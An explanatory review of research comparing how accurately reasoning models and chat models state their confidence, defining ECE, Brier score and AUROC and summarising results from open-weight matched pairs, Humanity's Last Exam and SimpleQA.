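# How accurately reasoning models state their confidence, compared with chat models

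## What is stated confidence, and how is it scored?

Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability a language model gives, in its own output, that its answer is right. It can be a number ("85%") or a phrase ("highly likely"). Researchers can get it by adding one line to the prompt and check it using a set of questions with known answers. If a model states 80% confidence on each of fifty questions, that number is accurate if forty of its answers are right and too high if only twenty-five are.

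Until late 2024, nearly all such checks used chat models, like the one behind the original ChatGPT. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and other developers soon released similar models. Published tests conflict on whether these reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than chat models. Some of the conflict arises because the tests measure different things, so the models and scores need to be defined exactly first.

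### Chat models, reasoning models and hybrids

Reasoning models and chat models both start as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chat model, the developer trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

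That last step has a side effect on confidence. A base model's output layer assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these token probabilities tend to match how often the model's answers are right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the match was generally worse in the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B than in the base version. Their explanation is that human feedback rewards a model for concentrating probability on the answer people like best, whatever the real odds among the possible answers.

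A reasoning model goes through a different final stage. The developer usually gives it problems with checkable answers, lets it write at length, and rewards it when a program finds the final answer correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this reward as a correctness label, 1 or 0, which doesn't depend on how sure the model claimed to be. A cheaper method is to train a smaller model to imitate reasoning written by a larger one, which is how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models.

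A reasoning model writes a thinking trace, the reasoning text that precedes its final answer. In open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the trace, which typically sits between a pair of special markers. Chat models can also reason step by step if the prompt asks for it (chain-of-thought prompting), so reasoning alone does not distinguish the two kinds of model. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by what the text contains as well as its length. In a thinking trace, the model tries alternatives, checks a candidate answer and abandons a line of reasoning that fails. It also often uses phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which chat models rarely produce.

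Some models can respond with or without reasoning first. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in one set of parameters. Yoon and colleagues switched the thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so the model went straight to its reply. These hybrid models are convenient for comparisons because both modes share the same training and only the reasoning differs. A "non-reasoning" control may therefore be a separate chat model or the same model with its reasoning switched off, which are different experiments.

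### Why ask the model at all

Someone who asks a model legal or medical questions may want to know which answers to pass to a specialist. One way to sort them is by the model's stated confidence, although this relies on the model's assessment of its own answers. Most alternatives are unavailable to users of closed models, which are commercial models that run only on the developer's servers.

Token probabilities are the obvious alternative to stated confidence, but some reasoning models do not return them. Microsoft's documentation, *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud, and still does in a later version that covers models up to GPT-5.5. The models' reasoning is also hidden, so users get a summary at best and cannot search the full trace for signs of doubt. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support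 in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and a reply confirmed that this was intended for the 3.X models. A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes GPT-5.1 returning token probabilities with its reasoning set to "none", the one setting in which it no longer works as a reasoning model.

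Even where they are available, token probabilities measure how likely each word is to follow the ones before it, which is slightly different from how likely the claim is to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before, so each may get a high probability even though the sentence is false. A stated confidence at least refers to the claim as a whole.

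The other option is repeated sampling, in which the user asks the same question several times and takes the share of matching answers as the confidence. This works on closed models and often works well, but the cost grows with every run, and reasoning models are already expensive to run once. For most closed reasoning models, stated confidence is the only confidence signal available from a single answer.

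### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties make a confidence number useful, and a model can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If *C* is the stated confidence and *Z* is the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), a model is perfectly calibrated when Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c* for every value *c* that it uses. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that gave 12% to all its right answers and 11% to all its wrong ones would discriminate perfectly.

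Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard score for calibration. The researcher sorts *N* answers into *B* bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers *n<sub>b</sub>* in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and its outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*:

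$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, and higher is better. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs where the right answer has more confidence}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tied pairs})}{R \times W}$$

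A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is what chance would give.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 of those right. It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Its overall accuracy is 65%.

In the first bin, the model states 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time. In the second, it states 60% and is right 50% of the time. So ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, is also 0.13 here (0.78 − 0.65), but only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If it were overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the gap but still add up in ECE.

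For the Brier score, each of the 45 right answers at 90% confidence adds 0.01, and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 60%, the 20 right answers add 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.2 + 7.2 = 23, more than half of it from the 15 wrong answers at 90%. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.23.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which here gives 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 pairs, the wrong answer does in 300, and the other 1,075 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. If ties counted for nothing, the same model would score 0.40 and look worse than chance. The rule for ties matters more for stated confidence than for most other signals, because models use so few distinct numbers.

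Now suppose the model drops all this and states 65% every time. There is one bin, its accuracy is 65%, and ECE is exactly zero. Yet the number carries no information about which answers to trust. Here are both cases, together with two others on the same 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
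| 75% on the same 60, 50% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.63 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.50 |

The useless constant also gets a slightly better Brier score than the original model, because the Brier score, which people sometimes recommend as the safe all-round choice, mixes the two properties. Lower scores are better, and the constant scores 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, while the original model scores 0.23. Separating a better group of answers from a worse one lowers the original model's score by 0.015, but overstating its confidence in both groups raises it by 0.0175.

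The third row shows why discrimination is more valuable than calibration. Anyone with a record of the model's past results could correct its miscalibration by relabelling its 90% as 75% and its 60% as 50%. But if a model gives every answer the same number, relabelling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A paper that reports only ECE therefore omits discrimination, which is the harder problem to fix. ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises.

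### What the tests of chat models found

The first results on chat models were encouraging. Tian and colleagues tested five models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. They asked each model for its best guess and a probability between 0 and 1, then compared that probability with the model's own distribution over answers. Several of the companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the distribution by sampling ten answers and counting how often each appeared. On the trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the sampled estimate, and the figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.068 and 0.140. In models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence could therefore be better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which the tuning had distorted.

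Asking a model to state its confidence did not always give better results. On the science questions, Claude 1 did worse when asked (0.265 against 0.216). With Llama 2, asking halved the calibration error on trivia but ranked the answers less well, as measured by accuracy on the questions the model was surest about. Even when asking helped, calibration could still be poor. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350, compared with 0.445 without asking.

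Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using harder material. They tested five models on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and object counting, and found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest the models may be imitating how people express confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.627, about the same as the made-up model above. GPT-3, the weakest, had an ECE of 0.52, and its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones at close to chance level.

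They also observed the constant-confidence problem in a real model. Prompted to reason step by step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence every time and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE of 0.064 looks excellent, but its stated confidence could not distinguish any of its wrong answers from its right ones. Repeated sampling did this much better in a test of GPT-3.5 on the same problems, where agreement among five answers reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for the confidence stated with a single step-by-step answer.

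Newer chat models were not obviously better at stating their confidence by the time o1 appeared. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, put 250 questions about logical fallacies to 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Both models stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, but only around two thirds of their answers were right. On a second task, about cause and effect, GPT-4o's stated confidence somewhat distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was right 80% of the time when it stated 95 or more and 60% of the time when it stated less.

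These results gave little reason to expect that reasoning would improve calibration. Tian and colleagues had tried several chain-of-thought prompts on GPT-3.5 and saw no noticeable gain. But their questions tested factual recall, and they left open whether their findings would apply to problems that need reasoning. A prompted chain of thought also tends to lead straight to an answer, while a thinking trace can contain a failed check or an alternative answer, which a sensible confidence estimate would take into account.

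It is equally plausible that the reasoning trace makes calibration worse, because a long argument for a wrong answer could raise the model's confidence in it. The habit of stating high confidence has not disappeared. When Wang and colleagues sampled stated confidence from three small open-weight reasoning models on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of each model's responses gave a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale along with right ones. A reasoning model could share that habit and still be better calibrated than a chat model, or better at ranking its answers. Finding out requires testing the two side by side, ideally with as few other differences between them as possible.

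## Are open-weight reasoning models better calibrated than chat models built on the same base?

Two studies from 2025 compared open-weight chat and reasoning models built on the same base model. Both found the reasoning models better calibrated on most tests, but the evidence that they are also better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones is less consistent. Developers of open-weight models often publish both kinds from the same base, which allows a closer comparison than models from different companies would. Models from different companies also differ in size, training text and much else that could explain a gap in calibration.

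### Six reasoning models and their chat counterparts

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each. Three of them (R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview) have the same chat counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct. The counterpart of GLM-Z1 is Zhipu's GLM-4, and that of EXAONE-Deep is LG's EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. The sixth model is the hybrid Qwen3, which the researchers ran both with thinking on and with it off.

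Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA (search-style questions with one clear answer) test factual recall. The other four sets are the maths and non-maths parts of two multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam with up to ten options per question). All models had the same instructions, which were to reason to an answer, assess their confidence in it, and then pick one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Some reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unless forced to.

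By Yoon and colleagues' count, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings (six models on six question sets). On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct were almost equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECE was 0.042 and 0.129. Here are four of the six pairs on one factual set and one maths set, with the chat model's score first:

| Chat model → reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | SuperGPQA maths ECE | SuperGPQA maths AUROC |
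|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.230 → 0.088 | 0.621 → 0.647 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.336 → 0.205 | 0.590 → 0.645 |

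Much of the difference on TriviaQA comes from how widely each model spread its confidence labels. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two bins, scored as 85% and 95% confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, and above 60% its confidence almost matched its accuracy. But its confidence rarely went below 55%, which is a problem on harder questions. On NonambigQA, it got only 49.1% right and its ECE was 0.195, better than the chat model's 0.297 but still poor.

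The better-calibrated model was sometimes less accurate. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than GLM-4 (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), but its accuracy was lower (57.0% against 64.0%).

The three exceptions Yoon and colleagues list are all in AUROC. GLM-4 scored higher than GLM-Z1 on both maths sets, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct scored higher than EXAONE-Deep on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA (0.567 against 0.542). The researchers attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A chat model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and the model chose the closest option instead. This difference separated enough right answers from wrong ones to raise AUROC, which the researchers consider an unearned advantage. That seems a little harsh, since a missing answer is good evidence of a mistake and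 a user could act on the lower number. But the advantage would disappear on open-ended questions, which have no options to check against.

The count of 33 needs some correction. For the multiple-choice sets, the paper's main table gives only the Brier score and AUROC, but the appendix also gives ECE. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was slightly worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's on the maths part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094), which makes a fourth exception.

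In the preprint, the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical in all 24 values, to three decimal places, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings still gives 33 of 36 settings. If the repeated row is counted once and ECE is included, the reasoning models score better than the chat models on all three measures in 26 of 30 settings, and on the Brier score alone in all 30.

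The reasoning model's advantage in calibration is also better supported than its advantage in discrimination, at least for the pair that Yoon and colleagues examined most closely. They drew five new samples of 1,000 questions to see how much the scores varied. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an average ECE of 0.051 and Qwen2.5-Instruct 0.100, with standard deviations of about 0.015. The average AUROCs were 0.789 and 0.774, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so the difference in AUROC could easily be noise.

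R1-Distill-Qwen's lead in AUROC disappeared in another check. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, but reasoning models usually run with some randomness. With the recommended amount of randomness, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, compared with 0.769 for the chat model. Its ECE was still much lower (0.070 against 0.129). GLM-Z1's lead of 0.10 in AUROC on the same questions is harder to dismiss.

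### Separating imitation from reinforcement learning

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models at three stages of training to separate the effect of imitating reasoning traces from that of reinforcement learning. The first stage is Qwen2.5-Instruct at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The second is R1-Distill-Qwen at the same two sizes, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them long reasoning traces. The third is DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to the R1-Distill models. (Skywork-32B is the model that Yoon and colleagues call OR1-Preview.) The paper also compares DeepSeek's large chat model, V3, with its reasoning model, R1.

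The models stated their confidence as a percentage after reasoning step by step, with room for up to 32,000 tokens. The tests were:

- AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of 30 competition maths problems, run five times
- GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions
- SuperGPQA, a sample of 1,500 questions
- the reasoning part of LiveBench, 150 logic puzzles, run five times.

Zeng and colleagues also ran two factual tests, where the smaller reasoning models mostly did no better than the chat models and often did worse. On the other four, each cell below gives ECE and then AUROC:

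| Model | Kind | AIME | GPQA | SuperGPQA | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 0.760 / 0.670 | 0.469 / 0.637 | 0.514 / 0.597 | 0.540 / 0.489 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | imitation | 0.342 / 0.847 | 0.244 / 0.737 | 0.386 / 0.633 | 0.265 / 0.766 |
| DeepCoder-14B | imitation, then RL | 0.222 / 0.873 | 0.225 / 0.779 | 0.378 / 0.627 | 0.222 / 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.752 / 0.695 | 0.411 / 0.603 | 0.446 / 0.644 | 0.472 / 0.556 |
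| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 0.240 / 0.813 | 0.217 / 0.798 | 0.352 / 0.659 | 0.152 / 0.777 |
| Skywork-32B | imitation, then RL | 0.183 / 0.928 | 0.174 / 0.790 | 0.298 / 0.665 | 0.074 / 0.876 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.570 / 0.798 | 0.354 / 0.719 | 0.427 / 0.645 | 0.389 / 0.696 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 0.136 / 0.942 | 0.082 / 0.793 | 0.160 / 0.657 | 0.081 / 0.908 |

ECE falls at every stage on all four tests. Most of the fall occurs between the chat model and the imitation model, where accuracy also rises sharply. On AIME, for example, Qwen2.5-32B got 9.67% right and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 65.7%. An accuracy gain that large can lower ECE by itself, so the rise in AUROC, from 0.695 to 0.813, is better evidence that the stated confidence levels improved.

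Reinforcement learning adds a smaller gain, which seems to carry over between subjects. DeepCoder was trained on coding and Skywork on maths, and both also became better calibrated on science. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as the drop in DeepCoder's ECE from 0.244 to 0.225 on the 198 GPQA questions. Skywork's gains are larger. On AIME, its ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.183 even though it was less accurate than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (51.3% against 65.7%), so higher accuracy can't explain that improvement.

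Yoon and colleagues' figures for the same two 32B models agree only partly. The version trained with reinforcement learning had a lower ECE on all four multiple-choice sets, for example 0.186 against 0.245 on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA. But its ECE was slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.052 against 0.042) and NonambigQA (0.219 against 0.195), and its AUROC was lower on both maths sets. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may therefore improve calibration mainly on problems that need working out.

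The results for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the most striking in the table and the hardest to interpret. R1's ECE was less than half of V3's on every test, but R1 was also much more accurate and, as Zeng and colleagues point out, is not a direct continuation of V3. On SuperGPQA, R1's ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.427 for V3, while AUROC hardly differed (0.657 and 0.645). R1's stated confidence was closer to its true success rate but almost no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Rescaling V3's confidence using its past results would have closed much of the ECE gap.

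R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seemed to do worse than Qwen2.5-32B on one measure, AUPRC-N, the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers. It measures how well low confidence singles out errors. To compute it, researchers flag answers from least to most confident and track what share of the flagged answers are wrong as they catch more of the errors. The score fell from 0.668 to 0.630 on GPQA and from 0.632 to 0.476 on LiveBench. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may be on harder or more ambiguous questions, where the model stays fairly confident.

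A simpler explanation is that the reasoning model made fewer errors. Flagging answers at random gives an AUPRC-N equal to the error rate, which on GPQA was 0.606 for the chat model and 0.374 for the reasoning model. The chat model beat chance by 0.06 and the reasoning model by 0.26. On LiveBench, the margins were 0.06 and 0.21. AUROC, whose chance level does not depend on accuracy, was also higher for the reasoning model on both tests. The reasoning model's low-confidence answers are less likely to be wrong than the chat model's, mainly because it makes fewer errors overall.

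### What a shared base leaves uncontrolled

Two models built on the same Qwen2.5 base have the same number of parameters and went through the same initial training on text, so neither size nor general knowledge can explain a large gap in calibration between them.

The two models' later training differs in several ways, and long reasoning is only one of them. Qwen2.5-Instruct went through the usual reinforcement learning for chat models, while DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen from the base model without that step. If such tuning distorts stated confidence, as it seems to have distorted Llama 2's token probabilities, part of the reasoning model's advantage comes from not having had it.

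R1-Distill-Qwen could also have learned to sound cautious from the imitation data, which would not necessarily make it well calibrated. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking and instruct models and found that training for long reasoning made models voice uncertainty more often. In the thinking models, however, voicing uncertainty had almost no relation to getting a given question right (a difference of 0.01). A separate behaviour that the paper labels "confidence calibration" had a much stronger relation (0.31), but the thinking models were no more likely to show it than the instruct models.

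Yoon and colleagues found that chat models also became better calibrated after seeing a few examples of long reasoning in the prompt, which is some evidence that the reasoning itself improves calibration. A more direct test is to compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Althoubi (2026) argues in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that comparing separate models can't show that reasoning caused any particular difference between them. Hybrid models make it possible to test how reasoning affects calibration.

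Qwen3 is the only hybrid in Yoon and colleagues' test, and it is unfortunately one of the two models with identical rows. The main table gives it an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.207 with thinking off and 0.063 with thinking on, but the second figure may belong to QwQ. Two of the paper's side experiments avoid this problem, because they include Qwen3 without QwQ and give different results. In one, the models chose a verbal label with no probability attached. In the other, they stated a probability directly, without bins. The first figure in each cell is with thinking off:

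| Question set and form of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, verbal label | 71.7% → 74.2% | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 |
| TriviaQA, direct probability | 70.7% → 74.2% | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 |
| NonambigQA, verbal label | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 |
| NonambigQA, direct probability | 50.9% → 51.7% | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

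Thinking raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.11 in all four cases, while accuracy hardly changed. It lowered ECE in three cases and made no difference in the fourth. This is probably the paper's best evidence that long reasoning improves stated confidence, because both sides of the comparison had the same training and thinking improved discrimination as well as calibration. However, the comparison covers only one model and two sets of factual questions.

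Part of the gain may come from a weak starting point. In the main test, Qwen3 with thinking off had the worst ECE of the four chat baselines on both factual sets. On TriviaQA it scored 0.207, while the other three scored between 0.084 and 0.130. At its accuracy of 71.1%, choosing "Almost certain" every time would have given an ECE of about 0.24, so it was not far from doing that. A hybrid model with thinking off may be worse at stating confidence than a model built only for chat.

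Switching thinking off also doesn't remove all of the reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the smaller Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Yoon and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step in both modes, so their test compares short, ordinary reasoning with long reasoning. If the models still do some long reasoning with thinking off, the test probably underestimates the effect of thinking.

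Another difficulty is that, even with the same weights, a model gets different questions wrong in the two modes. Althoubi had Qwen3 answer each problem eight times in each mode. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with thinking off, but on only 25 with it on. Comparing the model's confidence in its wrong answers across modes would therefore mean comparing a large group of problems with a small and probably harder one. Repeating the analysis on problems the model gets wrong in both modes would address this, but neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report such a comparison.

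Althoubi compared agreement among wrong answers with thinking on and off, which matters for anyone who uses repeated sampling instead of stated confidence. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks at two model sizes), and in all nine that had enough shared errors to check. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model. A thinking model is wrong less often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to repeat the same answer, so agreement between its samples is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The study did not measure stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether models also report higher confidence in repeated mistakes.

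### Tests from 2026

Newer results are mixed, and most measure something slightly different. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that instruct and reasoning models showed very similar trends across several ways of estimating confidence on TriviaQA and two other sets of short questions. The paper's explanation is that such questions need little reasoning, so the two kinds of model have little room to differ. But Yoon and colleagues found clear differences on TriviaQA. The 2026 paper also averaged over all the models of each kind, which could hide differences within matched pairs.

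In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Next Thinking had the highest AUROCs in their families, at 0.769 among three DeepSeek models and 0.745 among four Qwen models.

Cacioli then looked at why R1 scored higher than DeepSeek's V3.2, using 135 questions that V3.2 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. R1 got 47.4% of them right. On the rest, its confidence was only 1.8 points lower than V3.2's, a difference that was not statistically significant. R1 therefore seems to have scored better because it made fewer confident mistakes, which Cacioli calls "error removal", with no clear sign that it doubted the remaining ones more. The test somewhat favors R1, since almost any second model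 would correctly answer some questions chosen because the first model failed them, so the lack of extra doubt is stronger evidence than the share of questions R1 fixed.

Two further studies compared thinking and non-thinking versions of newer or larger models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which included the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in both modes, found that reported confidence tracked commitment more than correctness in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. *TRAPSBench* (2026) instead tested whether models abstained when asked questions about a video that the video could not answer. Thinking made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognise 4 to 13 percentage points more of these questions as unanswerable. Under standard prompting, the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL recognised fewer of them than the non-thinking version and more often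 invented an answer, usually by describing something that was not in the video.

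## What do tests of o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude show?

The companies behind o1, Gemini and Claude don't release their base models, so outside researchers can't build the matched pairs that made the open-weight comparisons fairly well controlled. Researchers compare finished products instead. The results mostly favour the reasoning models, but several of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear.

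### OpenAI's SimpleQA test

OpenAI ran an early test soon after it released o1-preview. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They measured calibration in two ways for two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and two chat models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

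In one test, Wei and colleagues asked four models for their best guess and a confidence as a percentage, then plotted accuracy against stated confidence. All four consistently overstated their confidence. They report that o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini. Both comparisons are between a larger and a smaller model of the same kind. Wei and colleagues draw no conclusion about how o1-preview compares with GPT-4o, which would help show how reasoning affects calibration, and they give no expected calibration error (ECE) or similar score for either model.

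For the other measurement, they sampled 100 answers to each question and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. o1-preview did best of the four models, and its answer frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The models never stated a number in this test, so it isn't evidence that o1-preview states its confidence better than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's reasoning models declined to answer more often than its chat models. In the main accuracy test, o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini only 0.9%, although both got about 8% right. o1-preview declined 9.2% and GPT-4o 1.0%. When o1-mini answered, it was still wrong almost 90% of the time. Some chat models declined even more often than the reasoning models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet declining 35% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku 75%.

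OpenAI's question writers kept a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This selection lowers models' accuracy without necessarily lowering their confidence, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would probably look somewhat overconfident on SimpleQA.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, applies the same kind of selection more strictly. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better on average than guessing. They also adopted SimpleQA's method of asking for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

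*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors of 84 to 89 percentage points for four chat models and 73 to 83 for four reasoning models. Like ECE, RMS calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

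Every reasoning model beat every chat model on calibration error, but much of the difference comes from accuracy. When a model is overconfident at nearly every level, its calibration error is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its mean confidence. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) gives the measured mean for four models, and the estimate is within three points of each. The table combines that paper's figures with those that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published in the journal version of the benchmark paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It shows measured means in brackets.

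| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Estimated mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | chat | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| o1 | reasoning | 8.0 | 83 | 91 (93) |
| DeepSeek-R1, text questions only | reasoning | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini, text questions only | reasoning | 13.4 | 80 | 93 (96) |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 18.1 | 57 | 75 (77) |
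| o3 | reasoning | 20.3 | 34 | 54 (55) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much lower calibration error than Gemini 1.5 Pro (72 against 88), apparently because it got more questions right while stating about the same confidence. The same goes for o1 compared with GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, GPT-5 and especially o3 did state lower confidence.

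Lower stated confidence is an improvement on a test this hard, but it doesn't show that a model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. With random numbers, o3's calibration error was 36, hardly worse than the 34 from its own confidence. The other three models had much lower errors with random numbers than with their own confidence (45 against 83 for o1, for example). o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly between 0 and 100, and its high-confidence answers were not clearly more accurate than its low-confidence ones. A model with o3's accuracy could have had an error of about zero by stating 20% every time.

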